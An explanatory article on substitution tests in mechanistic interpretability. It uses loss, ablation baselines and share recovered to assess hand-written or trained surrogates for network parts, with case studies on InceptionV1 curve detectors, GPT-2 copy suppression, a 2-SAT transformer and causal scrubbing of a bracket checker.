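# Replacing parts of a neural network with simpler substitutes as a test of understanding

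## What a substitution test is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not an engineer, adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so the finished network works without anyone knowing how. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work of finding out into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and checking the hypothesis. They criticize researchers in the field for too often skipping the third step and treating their hypotheses as conclusions.

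A substitution test checks an explanation of what part of a network does by replacing that part with something simpler that does the same job. For example, a researcher who believes that a part finds the previous word in the sentence can write a few lines of code that do this, swap the code in for the part and run the network again. If the network behaves as before, it is still an open question whether the researcher has understood the part.

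A substitution test replaces part of a neural network with something simpler to test how well that part is understood. The part being replaced is called the component, and may be a single neuron or a whole layer. Its replacement is called the surrogate, and may be a formula, a program, a set of hand-chosen weights, or a description in English. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the field's greatest ambition as rewriting entire networks in a form that people can follow more easily, while preserving their behaviour and performance.

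### How a transformer turns text into predictions

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or part of a word). The easiest way to see how it does this is to follow one token through the network, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

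The network first looks up a list of numbers for the token, its embedding, which carries general information about the token but not about the words around it. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running total is the residual stream, and every token position has its own. After the last block, a final step converts the total into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities.

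Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each contains several attention heads that work side by side. Beckmann and Queloz give the word "bank", which on its own may suggest a financial institution. If "water", "mud" and "fish" stand nearby, a head can copy information from those earlier positions into the stream for "bank", and the layers above then have a riverbank to work with. To decide where to read, the head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each available position, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The full table of these weights is the attention pattern. If A<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that position i puts on position j, and v<sub>j</sub> is the information the head extracts at j, then the head collects

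r<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>

and adds a transformed version of r<sub>i</sub> to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the two halves of this come apart completely: A settles which positions the head reads from, and separate weights settle what it moves. A researcher can therefore swap in a new table A and leave the rest of the head alone.

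Feedforward layers (also called MLPs) work on each position separately. They combine the information attention has gathered there and add related knowledge stored in their weights. For example, once an attention head has put "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, a feedforward layer can combine them into one landmark and add that it is in San Francisco.

Substitution is practical because a transformer's components add their outputs together. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and the heads within a layer run independently of one another. An experimenter can therefore replace one term in the sum and leave the other components running with their weights unchanged. But any error the substitute makes stays in the sum and changes the input to every later layer.

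### Loss and perplexity

Researchers usually measure whether a model "behaves as before" by its loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and 0 if it was one. These losses are then averaged over a long text. Paulo and Belrose report an average of 3.19 nats per token for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, on their test text.

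Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. Pythia's perplexity is about 24, which is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 24 tokens. Lower is better on both scales. An extra 0.1 nats of loss raises perplexity by about 10.5 percent whatever the starting loss, which helps when one group reports loss and another reports perplexity. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so using it to compare different models is risky. A substitution test mostly avoids this problem because it compares a network with an altered copy of itself.

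An altered network can match the original's average loss and still behave differently. Suppose the original gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next, and the altered network does the reverse. The average loss is identical, but the behaviour has changed at both positions. Some researchers therefore compare the altered network's outputs directly with the original's. This test is stricter, but to pass it the surrogate must reproduce the original's noise and quirks as well as whatever the researcher wanted to explain. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a looser test than either. Only the top-ranked answer counts, so a surrogate can shift many probabilities without changing any answers.

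### Four choices in every test

To run a substitution test, a researcher chooses which component to replace, what surrogate to replace it with, which inputs to run and how to measure behaviour. For example, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaces the attention pattern of a head with a Python program that receives only the text and returns a table of weights. The inputs are TinyStories, a collection of simple stories from which the programs were also derived, and six sets of reasoning questions from outside that collection. The paper measures the rise in perplexity on the stories and the accuracy on the questions.

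Any of these choices can change the result, including the choice of component. Heads and neurons are convenient units because programmers built networks out of them, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally divide along those lines, and that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. A simple surrogate may therefore capture one of a head's functions and miss the others, and it will still pass the test if the chosen inputs never require them. The component's size also matters. A bad surrogate for one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model often used in this research, may do little harm because the other 143 still work.

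### Surrogates, from hand-written to trained

It helps to order surrogates by how much a person has to know in order to make one.

Hand-written substitutes require the most understanding, because a researcher needs a definite idea of what the component computes to write the formula, program or weights directly. Sharkey and colleagues' review gives the example of an image-recognition network in which researchers replaced the parts of a curve detector with simple handcrafted ones.

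A machine can also write surrogates that a person could read. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write their 1,664 programs, in ordinary code, for the heads of four models. A program like this can pass the test even if nobody has read it or learned anything from it. Paulo and Belrose use English instead of code. One language model writes a one-sentence description of when a unit is active, and another reads the description alongside the text and estimates how active the unit should be. The surrogate is therefore the description together with the model that reads it, and if the test fails, either could be the cause.

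Other surrogates are made by simplifying the network's own activations, the numbers its components produce as it runs. An experimenter might record what a head computes over many texts and keep only the main directions of variation, or sort the results into a few typical cases. This takes some judgement about what to discard, but what remains still comes from the network. Causal scrubbing also uses the network's own activations, but it requires far more of the researcher, who must start with a full explanation of some behaviour. The method then swaps activations between inputs wherever the swap should be harmless if the explanation is true, making all the swaps at once.

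Surrogates trained to imitate a layer require the least prior understanding of it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace a feedforward layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer that learns to predict the original layer's output from its input. Only a few of the transcoder's units, called latents, may be active at a time. Paulo and Belrose trained one with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at once. A sparse autoencoder has the same shape, but it learns to reproduce the activations it receives. Researchers can train either one without knowing what the layer does; any understanding comes later, from inspecting the latents. A good imitation doesn't guarantee that this inspection will be informative. For example, an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent would be a lookup table with one entry per case. Karvonen,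 Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of evaluations for sparse autoencoders, observe that such an autoencoder could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and offer no insight.

A single experiment can mix the categories. Paulo and Belrose first train a transcoder, then replace the half that decides which latents are active with written descriptions of the latents.

### Ablation and the share recovered

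Suppose replacing one component of a network with a surrogate raises the network's loss from 3.19 to 3.29. Whether that is a good result depends on how much the component mattered. Researchers test this with ablation, which means disabling the component, and they do it in several ways.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. It is simple, and it is the usual way to represent having no component at all. But later layers were trained with that output always present, so an all-zero output may be unlike anything they received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the typical size and direction but removes everything that varies from one text to the next. Resampling ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, picked at random. The later layers then receive a realistic signal with the wrong information,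 which can reduce the network's performance more than giving them no information.

The place of the ablation matters as much as the kind. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the surrogate replaces the residual stream at one layer, so zero ablation there removes the embedding and everything that all earlier layers added, which is far more disruptive than ablating one head. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation of the stream as its baseline instead, because zeros push modern networks outside their normal range of activity and inflate the apparent damage.

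With a baseline in hand, the result of a test fits into one figure:

share recovered = (score of modified network − baseline) / (score of original network − baseline)

The experimenter runs the same text through the original network, the ablated network and the network with the surrogate, then calculates what share of the loss added by ablation the surrogate recovers. A share of 100 percent means that the network with the surrogate scores as well as the original, 0 percent means that it does no better than the ablated network, and a negative share means that it does worse. For example, Pythia's real loss is 3.19. If the loss were 3.69 under zero ablation and 3.29 with a surrogate (both invented figures), the share recovered would be (3.29 − 3.69) / (3.19 − 3.69), or 80 percent. If the experimenter instead used mean ablation and got a loss of 3.39, the same surrogate would score 50 percent,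 so shares calculated with different baselines are not comparable.

Karvonen and colleagues use this score with zero ablation as the baseline. They regard the trade-off between such fidelity scores and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder.

### The inference

Sharkey and colleagues put the reasoning behind substitution tests in one line: if an explanation is sufficient, researchers should be able to use it to build replacement parts. That runs from a good explanation to a working part. Someone who reports a successful test wants to travel the other way, from the working part to the good explanation, and then on to understanding. Written out, the steps are these:

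1. With the surrogate in place, the network's behaviour is preserved, on the chosen inputs and by the chosen measure.
2. The surrogate computes what the explanation attributes to the component, and nothing else.
3. Behaviour would not have survived if the component had really been doing something different.
4. Therefore the explanation is right.
5. Whoever has the right explanation of a component understands it.
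6. Therefore we understand the component.

Lines 4 and 6 are conclusions; the other four are premises, and each is open to objection. The experiment measures only line 1. Line 2 is easy to justify for a hand-written formula but much harder for a transcoder, whose thousands of latents may contain things that no explanation mentions. Line 5 depends on what "understand" means. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with the network. A substitution test covers only the inputs the experimenter ran, not arbitrary ones.

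The third premise depends on the difference between matching a component's outputs and matching the process that produces them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same ordered list by quite different steps. He then trains a transcoder to imitate a small network that returns the absolute values of a list of numbers, handling each number separately with two units, one for positive values and one for negative. On varied data, the transcoder learns the same two-unit solution. But when one particular input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, makes up about 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder adds a latent that responds to that input and produces the whole answer. It does this because training rewards using few latents, and this one replaces three. The transcoder's output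 for that input still matches the original's, but it comes from a memorised case instead of from handling each number separately.

Olah notes a limit on how far a substitute's method can differ from the network's. A transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to reproduce that layer's output. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained because their latents can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines them on a toy network of logical operations whose true circuit is known. They can match the network's behaviour while replacing a deep chain of steps with a sum of shallow ones, so the explanation has single steps where the network takes several.

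## Hand-written replacements: curve detectors, one GPT-2 attention head and a logic solver

A person who writes a surrogate by hand chooses every step, so unlike a trained transcoder, it cannot contain memorised cases that nobody knows about. But writing one is hard enough that people leave parts of it to the network or to a fitting procedure, and those parts can account for much of what the surrogate does.

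### Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image, and later layers apply their own grids to the results. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in its layer 3b. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

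Each of the ten neurons responds most strongly to a curve in one orientation. As the curve rotates away from that orientation, the neuron's response weakens and the next neuron's response strengthens. The team measured this using artificial curves of varying radius and orientation. Some of these curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Changing a curve's colour, brightness or texture made little difference.

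The network detects curves in stages, which Rohin Shah summarises in the Alignment Newsletter. Early layers contain Gabor filters, neurons that respond to an edge at a particular angle. The next neurons combine these edges into rough lines, later ones detect proper lines and small curves, and the neurons in 3b combine those into large curves. Neurons at each stage follow much the same rule, with positive weights for smaller pieces that lie along the shape they detect. For example, rising lines on the left, flat lines at the top and falling lines on the right excite an arch detector. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) explains that small curves bending the opposite way inhibit it.

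The whole circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed them. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces how much a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then rebuilt the detectors by hand. Olah, who made the first version, wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In the slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), he calls this a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rebuilding a program without looking at its code. According to Shah, Olah derived the weights from his understanding of the algorithm without looking at the original network's values, which rules out copying as the explanation for a match. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah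 on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called being able to hand-write weights "a very high standard for understanding systems".

On artificial curves, the hand-made neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Shah notes that, unlike the originals, they were not robust to colour or texture. Drawings that vary only radius and orientation test the hand-made neurons on the properties the explanation covers, where they ought to do well. In a photograph, the edge of a curve may be a change of colour or the place where fur meets grass, so the hand-made weights reproduce the geometry but leave out much of what makes the trained neurons useful. *Curve Detectors* describes finding curves across natural images as a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision.

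Comparing activations side by side also falls short of a substitution test, which requires putting the replacement into the network. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, Nanda writes that the team did insert its hand-coded neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no accuracy figure, and his list includes the question of how much of the original performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover. The result is good evidence that people learned a workable way to detect curves from the network, but without a figure it is weak evidence about how well the classifier runs on their version.

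Matching activations also doesn't show that InceptionV1 detects curves by the same method as the hand-written version. The evidence about method comes from reading the network's own weights, which show the detectors being built in stages. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) admit that this reading is incomplete, because the circuit also has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

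By 2023 Olah regarded superposition as the main obstacle to this kind of research. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Studying single neurons can therefore miss features, as happened with the curve family. *Curve Detectors* had found gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons cover, and suggested that neurons responding to two orientations at once helped to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found more curve detectors in those gaps, which no single neuron had revealed. So even a perfect copy of all ten neurons would not fully explain how InceptionV1 detects curves.

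### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain a single attention head in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). By their account, the head stops the model from repeating itself too readily. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

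The head's weights fit this account well. McDougall and colleagues calculated how every token's score changes when the head attends to a given token. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose scores fall most. They also calculated which token the head attends to most when earlier layers predict a given token, and for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary it is that same token. Both calculations use idealised inputs that contain one token's information at a time. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78 percent of the time.

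To test the account in the running model, they did not write a new head. They stripped the existing one down to the behaviour that the account predicts, which they call copy suppression-preserving ablation. The ablation edits the weighted sum of contributions that the head collects from earlier positions, as follows:

1. Apply the model's final scoring step to the residual stream just before the head, to see which tokens the model is already predicting. This technique is called the logit lens.
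2. Among the tokens in the text so far, find the 5 percent that these early predictions rate as most probable. Replace the contributions from all other positions with their averages.
3. Reduce each remaining contribution to its effect on the score of the token it came from, and keep that effect only if it lowers the score.

The third step is a projection. If c is the contribution from some position, and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of the token there, the ablation replaces c with

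min(0, c·u / |u|²) u

In the example, the head can still push down "love", but it can no longer do anything else that depends on the text.

McDougall and colleagues measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives token k the probability p<sub>k</sub> and the altered model gives it q<sub>k</sub>, the divergence is

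D = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub> / q<sub>k</sub>)

D measures how far the altered model's predictions diverge from the original model's, and it is zero when the two agree on every token. D<sub>stripped</sub> and D<sub>mean</sub> are the averages of D over OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, for the stripped-down head and for mean ablation of the head. The share of the effect that survives is 1 − D<sub>stripped</sub> / D<sub>mean</sub>. This is the share recovered with mean ablation as the baseline, since the original model's divergence from itself is zero.

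The stripped-down head kept 76.9 percent of the effect. Step 2 alone kept 95.2 percent and step 3 alone kept 81.1 percent, so most of the loss came from reducing each contribution to a single token's score. This is probably partly because the head also suppresses related words. After "prisons", for example, it suppresses "prison" as well, and the projection discards that effect.

The same ablation scores both higher and lower than 76.9 percent on other measures. It preserves 82 percent of the head's average effect on the loss, but the head does harm on almost as many tokens as it helps, and these effects cancel in an average. When McDougall and colleagues counted the size of every change and ignored its direction, the figure fell to 45 percent. They attribute part of the discrepancy to cases where the correct token was very improbable, so the head could change the loss considerably while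 barely changing the KL divergence. Still, an account that misses more than half of the token-by-token change in loss is incomplete in a way that the 76.9 percent figure doesn't show.

As a control, which many such tests lack, they applied the same kind of ablation to every head in the last three layers, including heads that do not suppress copies. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50 percent. Much of head 10.7's 76.9 percent may therefore reflect something common among late heads, such as acting mainly on the scores of the tokens they attend to. Its margin over the other heads is better evidence for copy suppression in particular than the 76.9 percent itself.

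Step 2 of the ablation selects which positions may contribute, but the original head still determines how strongly it attends to each one. The explanation covers little of this, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain when, or how much, the head suppresses in different contexts. Hayes and colleagues' Python programs, by contrast, have to supply the entire attention pattern.

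An appendix to *Copy Suppression* reports a stricter test of this point. The test leaves the head's outputs alone but recalculates its attention, using only how strongly the residual stream already points towards each token in the text. This version kept 25 percent of the effect. McDougall and colleagues raised this to 61 percent by including related words and learning a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The higher figure therefore depends partly on fitted numbers that no person wrote or explained. They did not identify the rest of the signal that guides the head's attention, writing, "We're not sure what this perpendicular component represents."

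The head also shows why removing a component can understate its importance. If an ablation upstream stops the model from predicting "love", head 10.7 no longer has to suppress the word, so the damage looks smaller than it was. McDougall and colleagues measured this self-repair on sentences where John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, who should be John. Three heads normally copy John's name to the output. When they ablated all three, later components made up for some of the damage, and head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39 percent of that compensation. A poor surrogate can look harmless for the same reason if an experimenter reports only the change in loss. The 76.9 percent figure avoids this problem because it covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its influence on the loss.

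It is less clear how far the explanation extends beyond this head. McDougall and colleagues used the same weight calculation to pick out two heads in the larger GPT-2 medium and found weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, but they did not work out the mechanism in either case.

### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

A description of a small enough network can cover everything from input to output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a standard logic problem. The task is to decide whether a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and half were satisfiable. The network correctly classified 99.76 percent of test formulas.

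They describe the trained network as a program in three parts, which they wrote out in Python:

- **A parser.** The first layer gathers the two terms of each clause into one position, so that the formula becomes a list of clauses. Palumbo and colleagues read this off the attention patterns, which show the second term in each clause attending to itself and the first.
- **An evaluator.** Five variables allow 32 combinations of true and false. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 feedforward neurons test the formula against particular combinations, and most of the others have almost no influence on the verdict.
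- **A final "or".** If any of the 34 neurons is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

The evaluator was the hard part, because its neurons do not divide the 32 combinations neatly among themselves. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of combinations and activates if any of them satisfies the formula. But for some neurons, a satisfying combination lowers the activation, which a list cannot express. They therefore also used a standard algorithm to learn a decision tree for each neuron, a series of yes-or-no questions about which combinations satisfy the formula. The trees are more accurate than the lists but harder to read, and they are not hand-written.

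To check the program against the network, they needed a way to translate between the two. One function, α, turns the network's activations into the program's terms, such as a list of clauses. Another, γ, turns the program's terms back into activations. Suppose the network passes activations z to a component t, and the program's counterpart to that component is h. Palumbo and colleagues set out two requirements, which they call axioms:

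- **Component equivalence:** α(t(z)) = h(α(z)). The program's step gives the same intermediate result as the network's.
- **Component replaceability:** if γ(h(α(z))) takes the place of t(z), the rest of the network still gives the same verdict.

The α before a component and the α after it are different functions because the program's terms change from step to step. Two further axioms apply the same requirements to running the program from the beginning up to a given point, so errors can accumulate. Each axiom's error rate ε is the share of formulas on which it fails. The table gives the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for ε for each of the two component axioms.

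| Part of the program | Intermediate result differs | Verdict changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluator, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Evaluator, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Final "or" | 0.43% | 0.43% |

Replaceability is a substitution test, and every part does well on it. Half the formulas are satisfiable, so a surrogate that always forced the same verdict would change about half the verdicts. Against that baseline, even the parser's surrogate, which changes 4.2 percent of verdicts, has a share recovered of about 92 percent.

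Of the two evaluators, the simple lists describe the neurons less accurately than the trees, getting at least one of the 34 wrong on up to 30.9 percent of formulas, but they preserve the verdict better. Someone who checked only the network's output would therefore choose the less accurate description.

The reason is the final "or". One active neuron is enough for a verdict of "satisfiable", so the surrogate can switch on the wrong neurons and still get the right answer. An evaluator that divided the 32 combinations among the neurons in an entirely different way should also pass, as long as every satisfying combination activated at least one neuron. Running the whole program from start to finish is no better a test of whether it uses the network's method. With the simple lists, the program disagrees with the network on at most 0.29 percent of formulas, but the network is right 99.76 percent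 of the time, so any correct 2-SAT solver would agree with the network about as often. Palumbo and colleagues make a related objection to causal scrubbing, which compares outputs and so can give different explanations the same score.

The substitution's success also depends partly on how the program's output is translated back into activations. When the program marks a neuron as active, γ sets its activation to 2, although α counts anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, replacing the evaluator changed about 13.5 percent of verdicts with the simple lists and 24.9 percent with the trees. Describing neurons only as active or inactive doesn't specify how active they should be, and the researchers chose a value that made the substitution reliable.

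Component equivalence compares intermediate results directly, but someone has to decide which results count as the same. For the parser, Palumbo and colleagues treated "A or B" and "B or A" as the same clause. This is reasonable because the two mean the same thing and their order makes little difference to the second layer. If the order had to match, the error would rise from 0.004 percent to 84.9 percent.

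The choice matters more in their second case, which re-examines a network that Nanda and colleagues had explained in 2023. This transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the explanation, it turns the numbers into sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them with the trigonometric rules for adding angles, and picks the answer that fits best. The original study had replaced components one at a time. Palumbo and colleagues also replaced everything up to a given point, and found a perfect match on their test data. For the middle step, however, they had counted two intermediate results as the same whenever they led to the same later behaviour. When they instead compared the values after rounding to one decimal place, the error rate for that step was 100 percent.

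## Causal scrubbing on a bracket checker and on induction heads

Palumbo and colleagues' results depended partly on γ, their function for turning a program's terms back into activations. Causal scrubbing needs no such function because it uses only activations recorded from the network itself. If an explanation implies that a component does the same job on two inputs, an experimenter can record the component's activations on one input and insert them while the network processes the other. The experimenter doesn't have to decide which activation stands for "satisfiable".

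Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. They objected that researchers checked explanations in ad hoc ways, so nobody could judge a result without knowing both the network and the explanation deeply. They wanted something closer to automated software tests. A researcher would write the explanation in a fixed form, and a standard procedure would derive the experiment from it and produce one score for the whole explanation.

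### What a hypothesis contains

An explanation in this fixed form is called a hypothesis, and it has three parts:

- **G**, the network drawn as a graph. Each node is a calculation, and the arrows show which results feed into it.
- **I**, a simpler graph of what the researcher thinks the network is doing. Its nodes compute things a person can name, such as whether a number is above 3.
- **c**, a map from each node of I to the node of G that supposedly does that job.

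The researcher can redraw G in any way that preserves its output on all the data, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms. The map must send different nodes of I to different nodes of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the corresponding nodes. According to the hypothesis, any node of G that the map leaves out is unimportant. The researcher also chooses a dataset and a measure of behaviour, usually the loss.

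Redwood Research tests the claim that if two inputs give the same value at a node of I, they are interchangeable at the corresponding node of G. This is weaker than a claim about how the value appears as an activation in G, which the map does not specify.

### The swaps in a toy network

The post's toy network takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is above 3. Its nodes A, B and C feed into a final node, D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D is true if either one is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and node C don't matter.

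Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), for which the right answer is "true" both times. The hypothesis allows some swaps between them and rules out one:

| Node | Value on (5, 6, 7) | Value on (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: is the first number above 3? | true | true | yes |
| B: is the second number above 3? | true | false | no |
| D: is either above 3? | true | true | yes |
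| C | unimportant | unimportant | yes |

It also allows swaps in what a node receives. Only the first number should matter to A, so A can take its first number from one input and the other two from somewhere else.

Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It starts from the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). Its right answer, "true", will decide the score.
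2. For D, pick a random input that gives D the same value, say (8, 0, 4).
3. From here on, match (8, 0, 4) instead of the reference. It makes A true and B false. For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, say (9, 2, 6). For B, pick one whose second number is not, say (1, 3, 5). For C, pick anything.
4. Give A the 9, with second and third numbers from yet another random input. Give B the 3, with random numbers in the other two places.
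5. Run the nodes on these inputs and compare the output with the reference's right answer.

By now the 5, 6 and 7 have all been replaced. If the hypothesis is right, D still receives one "true" and one "false", and the network still answers "true". The experimenter repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

Suppose that A really checks the second number and B the first. The network answers just as well as before, because the order of the inputs to an "or" doesn't matter. But in step 4, A would base its result on a random second number and B on a random first number. The output would be unrelated to the reference, and the loss would rise. Causal scrubbing can therefore catch an explanation that predicts the network's answers correctly but misdescribes what its parts do.

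If a component affects the output by several routes, the procedure uses a separate copy of the component for each route, each with its own input. The largest hypothesis for the bracket checker combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

The team uses resampling ablation instead of zero ablation because a component counts as unimportant if it carries no information the task needs, even if later layers need some signal from it. Zero ablation could also trigger self-repair in a network trained with parts randomly switched off, making a useful component look unimportant.

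### Testing a hand-written formula by scrubbing

Nothing so far involves a surrogate, but the freedom to redraw G makes one possible. If a researcher thinks that a formula f describes a component, then for any input x

component(x) = f(x) + [component(x) − f(x)]

This is true whatever f is. The researcher draws the two terms as separate nodes and declares the second, the remainder, unimportant. Scrubbing then takes the remainder from some other input x′, so that later layers receive

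f(x) + [component(x′) − f(x′)]

Everything specific to x now comes from the formula.

Direct substitution would supply f(x) alone, and neither test is always stricter. If the formula is too low by the same amount on every input, the remainder adds that amount back, so the error counts against the formula under direct substitution but not under scrubbing. If the error varies between inputs, scrubbing combines the error on x with an unrelated error on x′, which doubles the error's variance.

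The team used this device on one head of the bracket checker and on three heads of a small language model.

### The bracket checker

A string of brackets such as "(())()" is balanced if each opening bracket can be paired with a later closing bracket, with none left over. The team had trained a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The experiments used random strings, of which 26 percent were balanced. The model classified 99.99 percent of them correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

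One way to do this task is to walk through the string from right to left, going up a step at each ")" and down a step at each "(". The string is balanced if the walk ends at its starting height and never goes below it. For example, "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but its walk begins with a step down, so it fails. From earlier study of the network, the team believed that it runs both tests using proportions instead of heights, computing at each position the share of brackets from there to the right-hand end that are open. The walk ends at its starting height if the share for the whole string is exactly one half, and it never goes below that height if the share never exceeds one half at any position.

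Redwood Research split this explanation into three claims:

- Three heads carry the results to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the count is equal and the string starts with "(". Head 2.1 reports whether the walk stays above ground.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first bracket's position, where head 0.0 has written the share of open brackets in the whole string. The first bracket's own embedding supplies the rest.
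- Head 2.1 combines separate above-ground tests, one for each position.

The baseline for the share recovered is the network's loss when its answers are compared with randomly shuffled labels. The network would have this loss under the hypothesis that nothing inside it is related to the right answer.

| Claims tested | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
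| First | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| First and second | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| First and third | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

This baseline inflates the shares recovered. The network assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to every answer, so when the labels are shuffled it is confidently wrong 39 percent of the time, and the loss is very high. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 percent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. The full explanation has a loss of 1.22, which is worse, as the team later acknowledged. If this constant guess were the baseline, the share recovered would be about 48 percent for the first claim alone, about 8 percent for the first and second together, and about minus 113 percent for all three.

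The team's defence is that scrubbing leaves the network as confident as ever, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures give this some support, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time and the network scrubbed with the full explanation is right 82 percent of the time. So the explanation captures something about how the network distinguishes balanced from unbalanced strings, though much less than "72 percent" suggests.

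The hand-written formula belongs to the second claim. Head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current bracket and those to its right. Each open bracket contributes a vector v<sub>open</sub> and each closed one a vector v<sub>closed</sub>, which points in almost exactly the opposite direction. If p is the share of open brackets, the head's output should therefore be close to

f(p) = p v<sub>open</sub> + (1 − p) v<sub>closed</sub>

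The team rewrote the head as this formula plus a remainder and scrubbed the remainder. The loss was 0.53, compared with 0.55 when they tested the same claim without the formula, so using the formula did not measurably increase the loss.

The formula passed, but even a bad one would have lowered the share recovered only slightly. As a control, the team replaced head 0.0's entire output along these routes with its output on a random string, and the share fell from 88 to 84 percent. A completely uninformative formula would have had the same effect.

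The third claim was harder to get right. Testing it means drawing a separate string for each position that head 2.1 reads, and a false alarm at any one position is enough to make the head signal "unbalanced". The first version recovered 77 percent, with an average loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. The team then noticed that head 0.0 also puts some attention on brackets to the left of the current one. Adjusting the proportions to account for this raised recovery to 84 percent.

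### Why more specific claims score lower

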